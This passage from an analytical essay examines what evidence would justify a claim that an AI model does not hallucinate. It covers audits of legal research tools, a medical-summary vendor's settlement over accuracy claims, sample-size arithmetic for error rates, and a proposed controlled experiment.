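Proof checking works best when a short statement needs a long proof. Bastounis and colleagues mention that Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long. A mathematician can trust the theorem without reading them all, by confirming that the formal statement, with the definitions it uses, means that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. For a result like this, a checked proof comes closer to certainty than any number of test questions could.

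Proof checkers also have good uses outside pure mathematics. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, suggests verifying that a set of security policies is consistent, or that a critical algorithm is correct, given certain assumptions. He expects such problems to be easier than research mathematics. Physics is harder to formalise, partly because of its specialised notation. *FormalScience*, by Meadows, Zhang and Freitas, therefore keeps a human expert in the process, who needs little experience with formal languages.

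But much of science consists of claims about what exists or what happened, and these do not follow from axioms. The table gives some examples.

| Claim | What a proof could establish | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| This equation has no other solution | The whole claim, if the formal statement is right | Whether the equation describes the real system |
| The simulation conserves energy | That the algorithm conserves energy as the specification defines it | Whether the specification includes every relevant effect |
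| The new drug lowers blood pressure by 8 points | That the average follows from the recorded data | Whether the trial was sound and the records are true |
| The compound melts at 122 °C | That a conversion from another unit is right | The measurement |
| A 2021 paper reported this result | Nothing useful | The paper |

A formal system can take the lower claims as assumptions, but then it proves only what would follow if they were true. If a model invents a melting point and enters it as an assumption, Lean will accept every conclusion that validly follows from it.

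OpenAI proved that a smooth flow under the Navier–Stokes equations can develop a singularity, where the equations break down. But the equations treat a fluid as continuous, and water consists of molecules, so the theorem does not establish what real water would do as it approached that point.

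## What evidence would justify a claim of eliminated hallucination?

A proof cannot show that a model reports melting points or references correctly, so a developer who claims that it does needs test results. Companies in law, medicine and business software have advertised hallucination rates at or near zero. None of these claims rested on arithmetic, but outsiders have examined some of them closely, and the problems they found would also affect a claim about science.

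### Legal research tools sold as free of hallucination

In 2023 and 2024, LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its research tool Lexis+ AI. Its main competitor, Thomson Reuters, said it avoided hallucinations by relying on the trusted content in its Westlaw database. Both companies' tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a database for relevant documents and gives them to a language model along with the user's question.

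In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three of these tools on 202 legal questions. They registered the questions publicly in advance, so that they could not pick questions after seeing which ones the tools got wrong. Of these questions, 80 were general, 70 depended on the place or date, 30 were about simple facts, and 22 contained a false premise.

The researchers graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it made a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. An answer was incomplete if the tool refused or gave no source for its key claims, and accurate if it was correct and properly sourced. The last column of the table is calculated from the others.

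| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | about 45% |

All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4, which had no legal database. Ask Practical Law AI tied for the lowest rate, but mainly because it did not fully answer most questions. Its complete answers were wrong or badly sourced almost half the time.

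The LexisNexis slogan may still have been true in a narrow sense, since it covered only linked citations. When someone asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it gave a false answer with a working link to a real case that a different judge had decided.

These rates describe products from spring 2024 and are now out of date. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that both companies have since released newer tools. Thomson Reuters said its internal tests had found a lower rate.

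Later tests measured accuracy instead of hallucination. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about US state unemployment insurance law. Westlaw's survey tool got 58% right and Lexis+ AI 64%, while always answering "yes" would have scored 50%. Westlaw accepted only 300 characters per query, so the researchers had to cut much of the context that the other tools received.

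Other legal products did better in Vals AI's *VLAIR*, which collected answers to 200 research questions in July 2025. The four AI products it tested scored about 80% for accuracy and beat lawyers who worked without AI. But Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* reports that neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters took part. Vals AI also lets companies withdraw before publication, so the published results could be better than those of the market as a whole.

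The problem outlasted the 2024 products. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit found errors in a brief that a lawyer's staff had prepared with CoCounsel, a Westlaw tool. According to LLRX, the brief cited real authorities but contained false quotations and misleading arguments, and the court ruled that the real citations did not excuse the lawyer.

### A medical error rate below 1 in 100,000

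Pieces Technologies sells software that summarises hospital patients' records. In August 2023, it announced that the software had generated a million summaries with a "severe hallucination rate" below 0.1%, and that it was on track for less than one error in a million (Pieces Technologies, 2023). The company later advertised a rate below 1 in 100,000.

In September 2024, the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with Pieces, calling its figures "likely inaccurate" and saying they may have deceived hospitals. At least four major Texas hospitals were using the software. The announcement does not include a measured rate of how often the summaries were wrong.

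Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The company also said the attorney general's announcement misrepresented the agreement.

Under the settlement, Pieces must either explain clearly what its accuracy figures mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. Rangel (2024), in *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation*, adds that these duties last until 2029 and that the state will periodically check compliance.

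A hospital cannot interpret a company's rate of severe hallucinations without knowing which hallucinations the company counts as severe. The company can report very few severe ones while its summaries contain many that it considers minor.

### A perfect score on 37 questions

The company Acurai claims to have eliminated hallucination on part of RAGTruth, a public collection of questions, source passages and models' answers. In *100% Elimination of Hallucinations on RAGTruth for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo*, Wood and Forbes (2024) argue that models hallucinate because they confuse similar things. For example, a model asked about both calcium and magnesium may attribute the melting point of one to the other. Acurai therefore splits such a question into several, rewrites the passages as short statements, and sends the model only the statements about one substance at a time.

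Wood and Forbes selected 37 cases in which GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 Turbo had contradicted the passages. With Acurai's changes, the same models' answers matched the passages in all 37 cases. Wood and Forbes calculate a 95% confidence interval of 91% to 100% for the success rate, so the result is compatible with a hallucination in one of every 11 such answers.

The design leaves other doubts:

- Wood and Forbes graded their own system. They set aside the notes of RAGTruth's annotators, some of which they had found to be wrong. They did publish all the answers, so others can check the grading.
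- They tested only cases in which the models had failed before. The result does not show whether rewriting the passages introduces errors into answers that used to be right.
- They did not ask the original questions again without Acurai's changes. A model that answers partly at random will sometimes correct itself on a second attempt.
- They measured agreement with the supplied passages. If a passage is false, a faithful answer repeats the falsehood.

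Rewriting can also lose information. One passage called calcium a conductor of electricity "but a poor one" compared with most metals, and Acurai's version kept only the statement that calcium is a conductor.

Wood and Forbes acknowledge that the result applies only when the system receives a few relevant and factually correct passages, so it does not cover a scientist who asks about the literature without supplying any. Finding no hallucinations on one set of questions is evidence of a low hallucination rate on similar questions graded by the same rule. The upper limit on that rate depends on how many questions were tested.

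### Deciding what to test

To claim that a model does not hallucinate in scientific use, a developer should first state which model version, tools, settings, tasks and intended users the claim covers. Settings can greatly affect the answers. When Afane and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about three states at a time instead of all 50, 12 of 24 answers changed.

The developer should also publish its definition of hallucination and its grading rule before running the test. In a study by Stanford University (2026), physicians who reviewed 100 AI-written hospital summaries found hallucinations in 2% and inaccuracies in 20%. If those inaccuracies are false statements presented as true, the broad definition counts them as hallucinations, and the rate rises from 2% to at least 20%.

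The rule must also cover real sources that do not support the claims they are cited for. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes that testers judge the relation between each important claim and its source, because a real legal authority may not apply in the relevant place or on the relevant date. In science, a real paper about mice does not support a statement about human patients.

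The questions should come from real scientific use. A tester could draw them at random from requests that researchers have made, after removing confidential details. The set should include unanswerable questions, such as a request for a value that the supplied paper does not report or for the findings of a study that never took place. The developer should not see the questions beforehand.

Experts also need to check the answer key. In the unemployment insurance test, the key came from a survey by government lawyers. The researchers' own tool, STARA, gave 181 answers that appeared to cite nonexistent laws, but 135 of them were correct and cited laws the lawyers had missed. Correcting the key raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%.

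### Scoring the answers

Accuracy, hallucination and abstention belong together in the results, since a model that refuses every question has a hallucination rate of zero.

Longer answers also contain more statements that could be false. In Magesh and colleagues' study, Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI. If each statement has a 1% chance of being false, independently of the others, an answer with 10 statements has about a 10% chance of containing a hallucination, and one with 30 has about a 26% chance. A tester should therefore report the rate per answer and, if possible, per statement.

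Experts in the subject should do the grading without knowing which system wrote an answer. Some of the answers should go to two graders independently, to measure how often they agree. Magesh and colleagues had a fourth grader re-label 48 answers using only the written instructions, and the labels matched in 41 cases, or 85.4%. Some agreement happens by chance, so they also reported Cohen's kappa:

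kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means the graders agreed perfectly, and 0 means they agreed no more than chance would produce. The graders' kappa of 0.77 implies that chance alone would have produced about 37% agreement. If graders often disagree about what counts as a hallucination, a small difference between two systems is weak evidence that one hallucinates less.

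### Repetition and monitoring

Another team should then repeat the test with new questions, since a developer may train later models on the published ones. The team needs access to the product, which companies can refuse. Thomson Reuters turned down three requests from Magesh and colleagues to test its AI-Assisted Research product and granted access only after the researchers released their first results.

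Even a well-run test goes out of date. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes each study of legal AI as a snapshot of particular tools on particular tasks, in a field that changes faster than researchers can evaluate it. Magesh and colleagues noticed the tools' answers changing during their study.

A developer therefore has to keep checking answers after release rather than wait for complaints, because users do not report errors they fail to notice. If experts checked 100 randomly chosen answers each week, they would check 5,200 in a year. If they found no hallucinations, the upper limit on the hallucination rate would be about 0.06%, provided that the model and its users stayed the same.

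### How many answers the test needs

The 3/n rule for error-free arithmetic tests also applies to hallucinations. To support a rate below 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence, a developer needs about 300,000 graded outputs with no hallucinations, because 3/300,000 is 1/100,000. If an expert needs five minutes to check each output, the grading would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work.

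A low hallucination rate is still possible after one hallucination, but showing it takes more outputs. With one error in a sample of n outputs, the upper limit on the rate is about 4.74/n, compared with 3/n when there are no errors.

| Rate the developer wants to claim | Outputs needed with no hallucination | Outputs needed with one |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 474 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,740 |
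| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,400 |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 474,000 |

By the same rule, a perfect score on Magesh and colleagues' 202 questions would have supported only a rate below about 1.5%.

The numbers in the table hold only if the graders catch every hallucination. If they catch only a share s, the upper limit on the hallucination rate when they detect no errors becomes 3/(s × n). Graders who miss half would need to check 600,000 outputs to support a rate below 1 in 100,000. False alarms also become a problem at this scale. If graders wrongly flag one correct output in 1,000, they will flag about 300 in a set of 300,000 outputs, and someone will have to recheck each one.

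No sample of this kind can establish a rate of exactly zero.

### An experiment on the arithmetic claim

All of this would show how often a model hallucinates, but not whether exact arithmetic is the reason. To find out, researchers would need to change a model's arithmetic and keep everything else as similar as possible.

1. Take one base model with public weights and make three versions of it. Train the first on arithmetic until it makes no errors over a stated tested range. Give the second the same amount of training, by the same method, on other tasks that always have one correct answer, such as putting words in alphabetical order. Leave the third as it is.
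2. Repeat both kinds of training several times with different random settings, because two runs on the same data can produce different models.
3. Test the first version on new sums to confirm that it is exact over the stated range.
4. Ask every version the same 2,000 scientific questions, none of which involves a calculation. Half have a known answer, such as which species a paper studied. The other half have none, such as the year of publication of a paper that does not exist.
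5. Have experts grade the answers without knowing which version wrote them.

The second version is needed because any extra training can change how readily a model answers. Li and Liu included a control for the same reason, but their experiment did not produce a model with exact arithmetic.

The table shows some possible results. The percentages are the share of all 2,000 questions that led to a hallucination.

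| Arithmetic training | Other training | No extra training | What the result would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 20% | Supports the claim that exact arithmetic eliminates these hallucinations |
| 10% | 20% | 20% | Arithmetic training reduces hallucination but does not eliminate it |
| 10% | 10% | 20% | Extra training helps, whether or not it is arithmetic |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | Arithmetic training has no effect on these questions |
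| 30% | 20% | 20% | Arithmetic training makes hallucination worse |

Only the first result would support the full claim, and even then the upper limit on the hallucination rate would be 0.15%. The others would refute it, because a model with exact arithmetic would still be hallucinating, though the second would support the weaker claim that arithmetic training helps.

A lower hallucination rate counts as support only if the first version still answers as many of the answerable questions correctly. Otherwise, it may simply have learned to say "I don't know" more often. The researchers could test this further with a fourth version, trained on solvable and unsolvable arithmetic problems and rewarded for declining the unsolvable ones. If only that version improved, the reward for declining would be the likely cause.

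Two thousand questions are enough to detect a moderate effect. If the true rates are 20% and 15%, the standard error of the difference is at most about

√(0.20 × 0.80/2,000 + 0.15 × 0.85/2,000) = 1.2 percentage points,

so a gap of 5 points would be about four times the standard error. This covers only the chance involved in choosing the questions. The repeated training runs show how much the results also vary from run to run.

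The experiment is simpler for a model that uses a calculator for exact arithmetic, because researchers can ask the same questions with the calculator switched on and then off.

### Verification and validation

Scientists who build computer simulations already treat correct calculation and agreement with reality as separate matters. *How Science Works* (Highfield, 2026) describes three checks they use. Verification checks whether the program solves its equations correctly ("solving the equations right"). Validation checks whether the equations represent the real system well enough for the purpose ("solving the right equations"). Uncertainty quantification determines how much the answer could vary, given everything the scientists do not know precisely.

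A program can pass verification but fail validation. The raindrop code, for example, solves its equation exactly, but the equation leaves out air resistance.

The third check can also change the conclusion, as it did for CovidSim, a simulation from Imperial College London that influenced the British government's response to COVID-19 in 2020. Peter Coveney of University College London and his colleagues found that the program had 940 parameters, many of which it did not use for COVID-19. They varied 60 of them across plausible values in thousands of runs. Three of these, including the assumed effectiveness of social distancing, accounted for half to two-thirds of the variation in predicted deaths.

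In one scenario, the average death toll across these runs was almost double that of the single run in Imperial's best-known report. The difference came from uncertainty about the inputs, so more exact arithmetic in that single run would not have revealed it.

An arithmetic test is the part of verification that checks whether a language model evaluates an expression correctly. Validation covers whether the expression fits the problem and whether the facts and references around it are true. A tester can settle those questions only by comparing the output with measurements and sources.

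Uncertainty quantification is less developed for language models. Highfield reports that Coveney and Wouter Edeling have devised a way to estimate how uncertainty in a neural network's weights affects some of its predictions, but nobody has yet shown that it can detect a chatbot's hallucinations.

### Four ways to word a claim

The following sentences about an imaginary model run from a claim that arithmetic tests support to one that they cannot.

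1. "The model added 10,000 random pairs of 20-digit numbers without an error, using one prompt format." An arithmetic test supports this sentence completely. The developer could add that the error rate on such sums is below 0.03%, with 95% confidence.
2. "The model makes fewer calculation errors in chemistry problems when its calculator is on." An arithmetic test makes this plausible, but the developer also needs to run the model on chemistry problems with and without the calculator, and have chemists identify the cause of each error.
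3. "On 3,000 questions from working chemists, the model answered 80% correctly, abstained on 19% and gave false or unsupported answers to 1%." This needs the definition, expert grading and real questions described above. A perfect arithmetic score is no substitute for any of them.
4. "The model does not hallucinate in scientific work." No arithmetic test can support this sentence, because it covers statements that involve no arithmetic. Even 300,000 graded answers without a hallucination would support only a rate below 1 in 100,000, for the kinds of question in the test and under the stated definition.
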